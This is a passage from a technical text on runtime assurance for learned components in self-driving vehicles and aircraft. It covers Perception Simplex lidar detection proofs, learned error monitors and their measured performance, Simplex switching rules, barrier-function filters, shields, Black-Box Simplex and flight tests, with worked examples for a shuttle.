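Perception Simplex provides such a proof. It is named after Simplex, an older control-system design in which a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one when the system nears danger. Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, which keeps a system safe during operation by pairing an unverified component with a monitor and a *backup*, a conventional component that takes over when the monitor rejects the unverified one. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to perception. Their "mission layer" is a complete self-driving program, Baidu's Apollo 5.0,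 with learned obstacle detection. Their "safety layer" finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a published lidar algorithm that uses geometry and no machine learning.

The proof concerns the step in which the algorithm separates obstacles from the road. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. A beam that leaves the sensor at height *H* and points down at angle ξ is at height *H* − *D* tan ξ after travelling a horizontal distance *D*. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line between the last two points at each step. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and about 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold of 10°, the algorithm counts the new point and all points above it as an obstacle.

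Suppose that two beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope must then go from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one of the steps is 45° or more, and the algorithm cannot miss it. If only one beam hits, the algorithm detects the obstacle provided that the line from the last point on the road to that hit is steeper than 10°. These are the only two ways to detect an obstacle, so together they determine exactly how tall it must be at each distance. The beams spread out with distance, and the minimum height rises in uneven steps. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above all the steps to get a rule that people can use. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* when

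*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar, its mounting height and the threshold.

Take *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 m as illustrative values for the shuttle. An obstacle 0.5 m high is guaranteed to be detected as long as 0.5 ≥ 0.01*x* + 0.1, which gives *x* ≤ 40 m. The algorithm may well detect it at 50 m, since the straight line is conservative, but the designers cannot count on that. Lower obstacles have shorter guaranteed ranges:

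| Height of obstacle | Guaranteed detection range |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 40 m |
| 0.3 m | 20 m |
| 0.19 m | 9 m |
| 0.15 m | 5 m |
| 0.1 m or less | none |

The shuttle needs 9 m to stop from full speed, so the lowest obstacle it is sure to stop for is 19 cm high, with no margin. To be sure of stopping for a child lying on the road at a height of 15 cm, it would have to be travelling slowly enough to stop in 5 m. The formula thus shows that stopping for smaller obstacles requires either a better lidar or a lower speed.

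The proof requires the obstacle to be wide enough for a beam to hit it. This is easy to satisfy. For the lidar on the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, a width of 17 cm is enough at 75 m. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle. On those cars, the nearest point where a beam hits the road is 6.7 m away, so a separate, low-mounted sensor must cover anything nearer. That would include the child at 5 m if the shuttle had the same lidar. Bansal and colleagues extended the proof to leaning surfaces, sloping roads, small errors in measured distance, and obstacles that start above the ground, such as the body of a car.

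The hardest condition to meet is that every beam returns from the first solid thing it hits. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can violate this condition, as can extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces, so the guarantee might not cover a person in dark, wet clothing. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, less than the shuttle's stopping distance.

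The proof also doesn't cover the later steps of Depth Clustering, which group the points into objects and filter out noise. Filtering out noise reduces false interventions, but it might also remove a small obstacle. The designers would have to analyse these steps before claiming the guarantee for the whole lidar program.

While the vehicle drives, the safety layer repeats a short procedure whenever either list of obstacles changes:

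1. It takes each obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found and checks whether the mission layer's detections cover it.
2. If they do not, it calculates whether the obstacle and the vehicle could meet within the time the vehicle needs to stop.
3. If they could, it brakes.

The safety layer also keeps the vehicle below a maximum speed, calculated from the guaranteed detection range and the braking distance.

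Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away to satisfy the conditions. An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or in the wrong place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles. On its own, this is modest evidence. The cases are not independent, because the same vehicles appear in successive scans, and even 7,565 independent cases would only show a miss rate below about one in 2,500. Confidence in the detector has to come mainly from the proof, and the test makes it less likely that the proof's assumptions about real roads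 are wrong.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a vehicle approached a stationary car at various speeds and distances. In a third of them, they deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output. The calculated speed limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. Below it, the results were the same as for a vehicle that braked from the first instant, so the only collisions were those that no monitor could have prevented. Above it, the vehicle collided more often than one that braked immediately. The lidar algorithm took at most 38 milliseconds, while one stage of the learned detection took up to 129.

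The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away. It does not cover a person who walks into the shuttle's path, which is the case its designers would worry about most. It also does not cover bad decisions about obstacles that the network has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the mission layer detects it, the safety layer does not intervene, even if the vehicle then hits the deer, because swerving might be worse and the safety layer cannot judge that. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same approach to obstacle detection for air taxis.

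### Letting the safety layer use learned output

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for an object that the learned component missed but the vehicle would have passed safely. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the two layers exchange information to avoid such stops.

 

The first link runs from the safety layer to the learned planner. When the planner proposes an action that breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends it the constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that plan also fails the check. The final action is proven to be always safe if three assumptions hold. The check must never pass an unsafe action. The vehicle must start in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action must lead to another such state. The lidar's operating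 conditions must also hold. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, because every action the vehicle takes either has passed the check or is the safe fallback.

The second link is more contentious because it feeds learned output into the safety layer, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the lane boundaries detected by the ML component. If the ML component misses an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the safety layer brakes as before. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the safety layer only releases the throttle, and it ignores anything beyond that lane.

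To find out which learned outputs the safety layer may use, they drew the software as a graph. An arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, and a fault travels along each arrow with some probability. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at a single function that commands the vehicle. Three more theorems follow from this model:

- The safety layer may use a function that has no path to or from the learned obstacle detector. If that function works correctly, a missed obstacle still cannot cause a failure.
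- If that function and the obstacle detector both fail, the risk lies between that of Perception Simplex and that of a vehicle with no safety layer.
- The safety layer may not use a function on which the obstacle detector depends, such as a shared image-processing step, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its monitor.

They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, since these would create a loop that the model cannot handle.

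The case in which both functions fail deserves a closer look. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure by itself, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing catches it, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is:

| Design | Probability of failure | With *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 (illustrative) |
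|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.51 |

With these numbers, the risk rises fivefold, though only in the presumably rare case of a double fault. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal.

They defend the link by arguing that a vehicle needs both lane detection and brakes to drive safely, so the safety layer may assume that both work. The comparison is weak because engineers develop brakes to ASIL D but have no comparable safety evidence for a learned lane detector. A small lane error may also be harmless on an empty road and become dangerous only when it makes a person in the shuttle's path appear to be in the next lane. The ML component and its protection can also suffer a *common-cause failure*, in which one condition makes both fail together, even if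 neither affects the other. For example, low sun could hide both the person and the lane markings. The shuttle's designers could avoid the problem by storing its fixed route in a conventional map.

The researchers measured the benefit of the link but not this risk. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, with clear weather and no traffic, and assumed correct lane detection. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, and ran each design ten times in each of two scenarios. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the unprotected ML component crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. When it was in the neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but the unprotected component finished all ten runs, Perception Simplex finished one, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. The researchers had to test the first link in a different simulator,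 nuPlan, because the ML component in CARLA could not accept constraints. In nuPlan, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs by replanning in time.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

A neural network that processes camera images can make many errors that nobody can write an explicit rule to detect, so researchers train monitors on data. The best-known kind is the *out-of-distribution detector*, or novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input if the score is too high. Such a detector is useful because a measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat checking that inputs meet this condition as essential to any performance guarantee.

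A novelty detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, can miss errors on familiar inputs and reject correct outputs on unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much safety a perfect detector would provide, which they could simulate because they knew which test images were novel. Across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks, it usually missed a substantial share of the errors. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, it typically missed more than 7 per cent of the networks' errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. For changes in brightness or blur, it did worse and also rejected many correct outputs. Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

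Dario and colleagues did so in their runway experiment. Besides the approach-cone check, they built a novelty detector that measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data. A third monitor looks inside the network. It records the values in the last layer for correct detections, draws boxes round them, and rejects any detection whose values fall outside. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of 2,212 test images. Converted into shares of the wrong and correct outputs, the results were:

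| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's last layer | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors rejected nearly equal shares of correct and wrong outputs, as random rejection would, so they were barely better than chance at finding errors. All three together still missed half of the wrong outputs and discarded two-fifths of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

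The novelty detector did better on deliberately degraded images, the kind it was designed for. Under the heaviest defocus blur, it caught every error. In the thickest simulated fog, it caught 96 per cent of them, but only by rejecting nearly all the images, including most of those on which the network was right. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, it caught just 16 per cent of the errors.

Other researchers train monitors specifically to predict missed objects. TRIM, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built, summarises the internal activity of a learned lidar detector over several scans and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user ahead. They tested it on 6,019 scans, of which 918 contained a miss. Designers can make such a monitor more sensitive, at the price of more false alarms:

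| Scans with a miss that TRIM catches | Scans without a miss that it rejects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At 99 per cent, every version Yatbaz and colleagues tried rejected more than nine in ten of the good scans. The detector's own confidence score was worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high-confidence detections. They present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

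The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of a person detector with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and rejects the image when the two disagree. The person detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the people in a standard set of photographs. With the monitor set to a level meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the accepted images. Using three established novelty detectors in place of the monitor raised the figure only to about 65 per cent. Even with the new monitor, the person detector missed about one person in six in the accepted images, and more than one in four in photographs with rain, snow or fog.

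Headline scores for these detectors can mislead. A common score is the false-positive rate at a 95 per cent true-positive rate, but researchers disagree on what counts as a positive. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a positive is an anomaly, so a false positive is a false intervention. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, a positive is a normal image, so a false positive is a dangerous image that the detector accepts. The benchmark also shows that a detector can separate normal and unusual images well on average and still make many errors at the strict settings that safety requires. The test method also affects these scores. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a less careful pilot study would have made a new detection method's advantage look about ten times as large as in the main experiment.

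### Evidence for a learned monitor

Like the network it checks, a learned monitor has no complete specification, so it cannot replace the lidar program at ASIL D. Even a simple check of image brightness is only partly conventional. Engineers can verify the code that compares brightness with a limit, but the limit comes from the training data, and no proof shows that the network works on one side of the limit and fails on the other.

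Common-cause failures are also more likely when a monitor reads the same image as the network, or the network's own internal values, because both then depend on the same information. If glare hides a person, for example, the image may contain too little information for either to detect them.

Learned monitors can still be useful. The shuttle's designers could let one reduce the speed when it signals a possible missed detection, and leave emergency braking to the lidar program. A false intervention would then delay the passengers by a few seconds instead of throwing them to the floor, although the designers would still have to limit how often it happened. The monitor might even help with the child lying on the road, whom the lidar program cannot reliably detect. The designers could not claim credit for this in the safety case without evidence of how often the monitor works.

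That evidence is slow to collect, because the designers can check whether the monitor catches misses only when the network makes one. To show that the monitor overlooks no more than one miss in 100, they need it to catch about 300 independent misses without overlooking any. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the hundred shuttles would have to encounter about 300,000 obstacles, which would take about 300 days. The designers could stage misses on a track, but they would then have to show that the staged misses resemble real ones. Retraining the network would restart the count, because it would then miss different obstacles.

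## Handing control to a conventional backup

When a monitor rejects the network's output, a backup has to take control of the vehicle early enough to prevent an accident. Engineers therefore need a rule for when to hand over control.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the usual arrangement, called Simplex. In every control cycle, verified decision logic chooses between the commands of a complex, unverified controller and a simple, verified backup. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

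Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not change, add or delete items, and then check whether the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the check fails or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person took the fast program's place.

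Driving commands are harder to check, because no quick test shows whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only the state the command would lead to. If the backup could still stabilise the system from that state, the decision logic lets the command through, whether or not it is the right one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's normal flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

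Engineers must verify that faults in the unverified controller cannot corrupt the backup or the decision logic, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have assumed possible. A shuttle whose lidar program shared a processor with the network might lack the first two properties, since a malfunctioning network could overwrite the program's memory or use up its computing time.

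The design has outlasted several generations of controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision-language models.

### When to switch

A car 1 m from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. The decision logic must therefore keep the system within its *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe from then on.

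Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed command and *w* a disturbance such as a gust or a slippery patch. A model *f* of the vehicle predicts the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*). The recoverable region *R* must have two properties:

- Every state in *R* is safe.
- If the backup acts from any state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*, for every disturbance that the designers allow for.

Under the switching rule, the decision logic accepts *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) lies in *R* for every allowed *w*, and otherwise uses the backup's command. Suppose the system starts in *R*. The next state is then also in *R*, because of the switching rule if the logic accepts *u* and because of the second property if it rejects *u*. Engineers can repeat this argument for each cycle to prove that the system never leaves *R*. The proof assumes nothing about the ML component, so it holds even if the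 component issues random commands.

For a worked example, imagine a faster version of the shuttle, built for public roads. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its backup takes 0.3 s to apply the brakes, and it then slows at 6 m/s². All these figures are illustrative. Its stopping distance is

0.3 × 20 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m

The lidar has the guaranteed range given earlier, 40 m for an obstacle 0.5 m high, so the vehicle can just stop in time. More generally, a state with speed *v* and distance *d* to a stationary obstacle is recoverable if

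*d* ≥ 0.3*v* + *v*² / 12

Strictly, the state must also record whether the brakes have taken hold, because the delay counts only once.

The spare 0.7 m is less than it seems. At 20 m/s the vehicle covers it in about 0.03 s. If the decision logic runs every 0.1 s, an obstacle that comes into range just after one check will be 2 m closer at the next. The rule therefore has to look one cycle ahead, and the distance it requires depends on the proposed command:

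| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance required |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 42.1 m |
| Hold speed | 41.3 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| Hand over to the backup now | 39.3 m |

The logic must allow for an obstacle just beyond 40 m, even when the road appears empty. The vehicle therefore cannot hold 20 m/s and is limited to about 19.6 m/s. For obstacles 0.3 m high, which the lidar is guaranteed to detect only within 20 m, the limit drops to about 13 m/s.

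Few systems have a recoverable region as simple as this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that if the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can calculate a backup and its decision logic together by solving a standard matrix problem. The check during operation then takes only a few multiplications. Nonlinear systems have no such direct method, so engineers have to settle for a smaller region they can prove recoverable. This is still safe, but the backup intervenes sooner and more often.

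*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups methods for building switching logic into three types. Engineers can work out an algebraic condition in advance, which may require predicting only one control period ahead. They can store a fixed approximation of the safe region. Or they can have the computer prove during operation that a particular command is recoverable, which gives the ML component more freedom but takes more computing time.

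### Correcting the command

A full takeover can be harsh. If the learned driving software asks for slightly too much speed, the backup brakes as hard as it would for a software crash. Engineers can instead install a filter that changes the command only as much as safety requires.

One such filter uses a *control barrier function*, a formula *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. For the faster shuttle, *h* can be the spare distance:

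*h* = *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*² / 12

The filter lets the spare distance, *h*, shrink no faster than a rate proportional to how much is left. The rate of change of *h* must be at least −α*h*, where α is a constant the designers choose. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative. In each cycle, the filter looks for the command that satisfies this condition with the least change from the ML component's command.

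For the shuttle, the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

*a* ≤ (α*h* − *v*) / (0.3 + *v*/6)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20.7 m | 0.2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10.7 m | −2.6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5.7 m | −3.9 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0.7 m | −5.3 m/s² |

This simple version treats the braking delay only as extra distance and otherwise assumes the brakes respond at once. The vehicle can slow down gradually if the lidar detects the obstacle at 60 m, but if the lidar first detects it at 40 m, the filter applies almost full braking and is hardly gentler than a takeover. Gentle corrections therefore require detecting obstacles well beyond the stopping distance.

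In every state the filter may encounter, at least one command must satisfy the condition. Inside the shuttle's recoverable region, the condition never requires braking harder than 6 m/s², so such a command always exists on a dry road. But suppose the designers add a rule against braking harder than 4 m/s² when a lorry is close behind. At 40 m, no command satisfies both rules. Mehmood and colleagues point out that such a filter can become unsafe if its optimisation problem has no solution, or if the solver finds a poor one. When the equations are simple, the problem is usually small enough to solve in every cycle, but when they are not, solving it can be slow and unreliable.

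A *shield* does a similar job for systems that engineers can model with a finite number of states and actions. The engineers calculate in advance which actions in each state keep the system inside the recoverable region, and store the results in a table. During operation, the shield checks the ML component's action against the table and replaces it if it is not permitted. The model must cover every relevant state, and each permitted state must have at least one permitted action.

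Looking up the action takes almost no time, but the table can become very large. With steps of 0.5 m up to 60 m and 0.5 m/s up to 20 m/s, the shuttle's distance and speed give about 4,800 combinations. A second object with its own distance and speed would raise this to about 23 million. Engineers can shrink the table by using coarser steps, but the shield must then allow for the worst case within each step, so it will intervene more often.

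### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex treats the learned controller as a black box. Mehmood and colleagues treat the backup as one too, so it can be a neural network or any other unverified program. The decision logic doesn't need access to either controller's internals because it checks the commands they produce.

In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. For the shuttle, the sequence might be "hold speed for 0.1 s, then brake fully until stopped". The decision logic predicts what would happen if the vehicle carried out the sequence and then repeated the last command forever. If every predicted state is safe, the logic stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the logic discards the new sequence and continues with the stored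 one.

The proof of safety resembles the one for Simplex. The system must start with a sequence that is safe indefinitely, such as staying parked. The decision logic only replaces a safe sequence with another safe one, so the system always has one to follow. A second theorem, on unnecessary interventions, shows that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the decision logic recognises every safe sequence. A poor backup makes the system overcautious but not unsafe.

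Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation. Twelve robots with deliberately weakened controllers started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision logic rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without a collision. The smallest gap between two robots was 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In a similar scene with seven robots, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds when it allowed for errors in measured position and speed, and about 2 milliseconds for disturbances.

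They also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, with compressed ACAS Xu networks as the unverified backup. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both designs were safe. The networks kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart because it interfered less with their routes.

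With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. The half-foot margin was enough only because the decision logic and the simulated aircraft used the same equations. Real aircraft in gusty air would need a larger margin. Computing time would also be a problem. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so in the 2 s between decisions, one processor could predict the motion of all fifteen for only about 7 s ahead, but the aircraft needed nearly a minute to reach the centre of the circle. Running the predictions in parallel would help, and if a check still ran late, the aircraft would follow their stored commands.

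The four methods differ mainly in what engineers have to establish beforehand and what the computer has to do during operation:

| Method | Condition for safety | Computing during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup with a known recoverable region | Compare a predicted state with the region |
| Shield | A complete finite model with a permitted action in every permitted state | Look up a table, which may be very large |
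| Barrier function | A permitted command within the limits of the brakes and steering in every state | Solve an optimisation problem each cycle |
| Black-Box Simplex | A safe stored sequence at the start and a correct checker | Predict the outcome of a whole sequence each cycle |

All four also need an accurate model of the vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* favours Simplex for small onboard computers, because filters can switch on and off rapidly and detailed predictions take too long to compute.

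### Experiments with learned taxiing and collision avoidance

Around 2020, engineers tried runtime assurance on an aircraft that steered itself on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, which Collins Aerospace developed in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. The runtime assurance had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard.

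Three conventional monitors each estimated the same distance. One used satellite positioning, another looked for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and the third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The inertial monitor was the last resort and started from the best estimate of the other two, presumably because its errors accumulate.

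A contingency manager then commanded the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. It based this choice on both the aircraft's position and where it would come to rest if it stopped, which is a form of the recoverable-region rule. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft could often avoid a full stop. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. According to *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the architecture was based on ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex functions in uncrewed aircraft.

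The team deliberately trained networks badly to create faults. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The programme also ran tests on a small aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the protection detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it. When something obscured the camera or corrupted its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. These tests showed that the mechanism worked against faults the engineers had chosen, but did not measure how often it would fail in service.

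The next phase dealt with mid-air collision avoidance. The network proposed a manoeuvre of five waypoints, and the design added a monitor, a contingency manager and a baseline avoidance function. The aim was to keep the required separation, assuming other aircraft behaved in certain ways.

The network needed this protection. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis with Marabou, a tool that searches for inputs on which a network breaks a stated rule. The network always turned away when the two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but it did not always turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. In six typical encounters, it behaved as the engineers expected in only one. An earlier controlled flight test with two light aircraft had been successful and had not revealed how unreliable the network was.

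Cofer also questioned whether engineers can always devise monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because stopping is simple and safe, but an avoidance manoeuvre in traffic is more complicated. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA.

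### Later flight tests

Researchers have since flown several related systems. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests in which drones stood in for spacecraft and carried out an inspection task using learned controllers protected by runtime assurance. NASA tested small drones that assess risks in flight and start contingency manoeuvres automatically or through the pilot. Ancel (2024) describes this protection as independent of the unassured autopilot.

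The aircraft in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) used cameras to detect and avoid other traffic. The researchers first tested the system in a detailed simulation that ran on the flight hardware, then flew it for about 80 hours at two sites. That is substantial for a research campaign but provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if no failures occurred, 80 hours of flight would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than about once every 27 hours.

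A conventional backup also has an operating domain. In 2026, Reliable Robotics staged encounters between an autonomous Cessna Caravan and other aircraft around a Californian airport. According to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026), the tests confirmed that the collision-avoidance system ACAS X behaves differently near airports than en route. Designers who rely on ACAS X as a backup therefore need evidence from both settings.

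### When the backup is inadequate

A backup needs a *safe state*, a condition that the system can reach and hold without unacceptable risk. In a quiet business park, the shuttle can stop. On a public road at 20 m/s, stopping is riskier. A driver 20 m behind who takes 1.5 s to react would hit the vehicle even with equally good brakes, because the driver would travel 30 m before braking. Stopping on a level crossing would be worse. Designers can partly solve this with conventional rules, such as one that lets the vehicle enter a crossing only when the far side is clear.

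Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. In their proof, circling stays safe forever, but the aircraft will run out of fuel. The recoverable region should therefore include only states in which each aircraft has enough fuel to reach a runway.

The backup can also start from outdated information. Suppose the faster shuttle's lidar data is 0.2 s old when the backup takes over. An obstacle recorded at 40 m is now 36 m away, and the shuttle hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). A backup that has been idle may also hold old values for speed or steering angle and begin with a jerk. Engineers can avoid these problems by running the backup on live data while the ML component has control, and by adding the distance travelled during the data delay to the stopping distance.

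An inaccurate model of the vehicle causes the same kind of error. If worn tyres and rain reduce the shuttle's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², it needs 46 m to stop and hits an obstacle 40 m away at nearly 8 m/s. The decision logic still works as the engineers proved it would, but their proof assumed braking of 6 m/s². The designers have to base the speed limit on the worst braking they expect, which lowers it to about 18.1 m/s. They also need a way to detect when the brakes perform even worse.

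Some backups reach safety too slowly. For example, a backup may be proven to return a vehicle to its lane eventually, but a lorry could hit the vehicle before then. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing design methods for ignoring the deadline by which the backup must correct the system's course, and their own method includes one.

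Repeated switching creates its own problems. If the backup brakes only until the shuttle is just inside the recoverable region and then returns control, the learned software may immediately accelerate again. The backup then has to brake again, and the passengers lurch back and forth. In some systems, switching rapidly between two controllers can cause instability even though each is stable by itself.

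The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this to a learned controller in a balancing task. The backup takes over at the edge of the estimated recoverable region, but returns control only when the system is inside a much smaller region near equilibrium, whose size the researchers set by experiment. For the faster shuttle, the designers might require 15 m of spare distance for two seconds before the backup returns control. A larger gap between the two thresholds prevents more switching but keeps the backup in control for longer, so the vehicle spends more time driving slowly or standing still.

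### Commands that are safe but defeat the mission

A command can satisfy every safety check and still make it impossible to finish the journey. The shuttle might take a long diversion and then lack the battery charge to reach its last stop. The lidar program would not intervene, because the shuttle never comes near an obstacle.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied such failures in a driving simulator. Each simulated vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. The researchers inserted faults into the high-level commands, so that the vehicle skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or wasted its budget. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would make the vehicle unsafe or the mission impossible. They ran each design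 108 times:

| Protection | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts vehicle safety and mission progress | 73% | 15% |

Simplex did not detect any of the mission faults because its rules did not cover checkpoints or fuel. The monitor of the current mission state detected 41 per cent of the faults but often acted too late. The new monitor did better by predicting future states. It completed just over half of the missions when it looked one or two steps ahead, and 72 per cent when it looked four steps ahead. Longer predictions brought almost no further gain.

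The result also held for a learned controller, though in only 36 runs per design. The controller completed 28 per cent of its missions alone, 25 per cent with Simplex and 75 per cent with the new monitor. In fault-free runs with four-step predictions, the monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of feasible commands. This rate varied irregularly with prediction length, so it is only a rough estimate.

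The new monitor still failed in 30 of the 108 runs. In all 30, the backup took over but could not rescue the mission, and in 24 the vehicle also broke a safety limit. Dense traffic contributed to 21 failures. The backup could only follow its lane cautiously and slow down, so it often could not reach a missed checkpoint. Tsai and Hariri recommend a stronger backup that can plan a new route. Such a backup would be a much larger program than an emergency brake, and engineers would have to verify it as well.

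## Calculating how much risk the conventional part removes

A protected system fails dangerously only if the ML component makes a dangerous error and the protection then fails to stop it. The probability is

P(system fails) = *p* × *q*

where *p* is the chance that the ML component fails dangerously and *q* is the chance that the protection fails, given that the ML component has. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any pair of components. The hard part is finding *q*.

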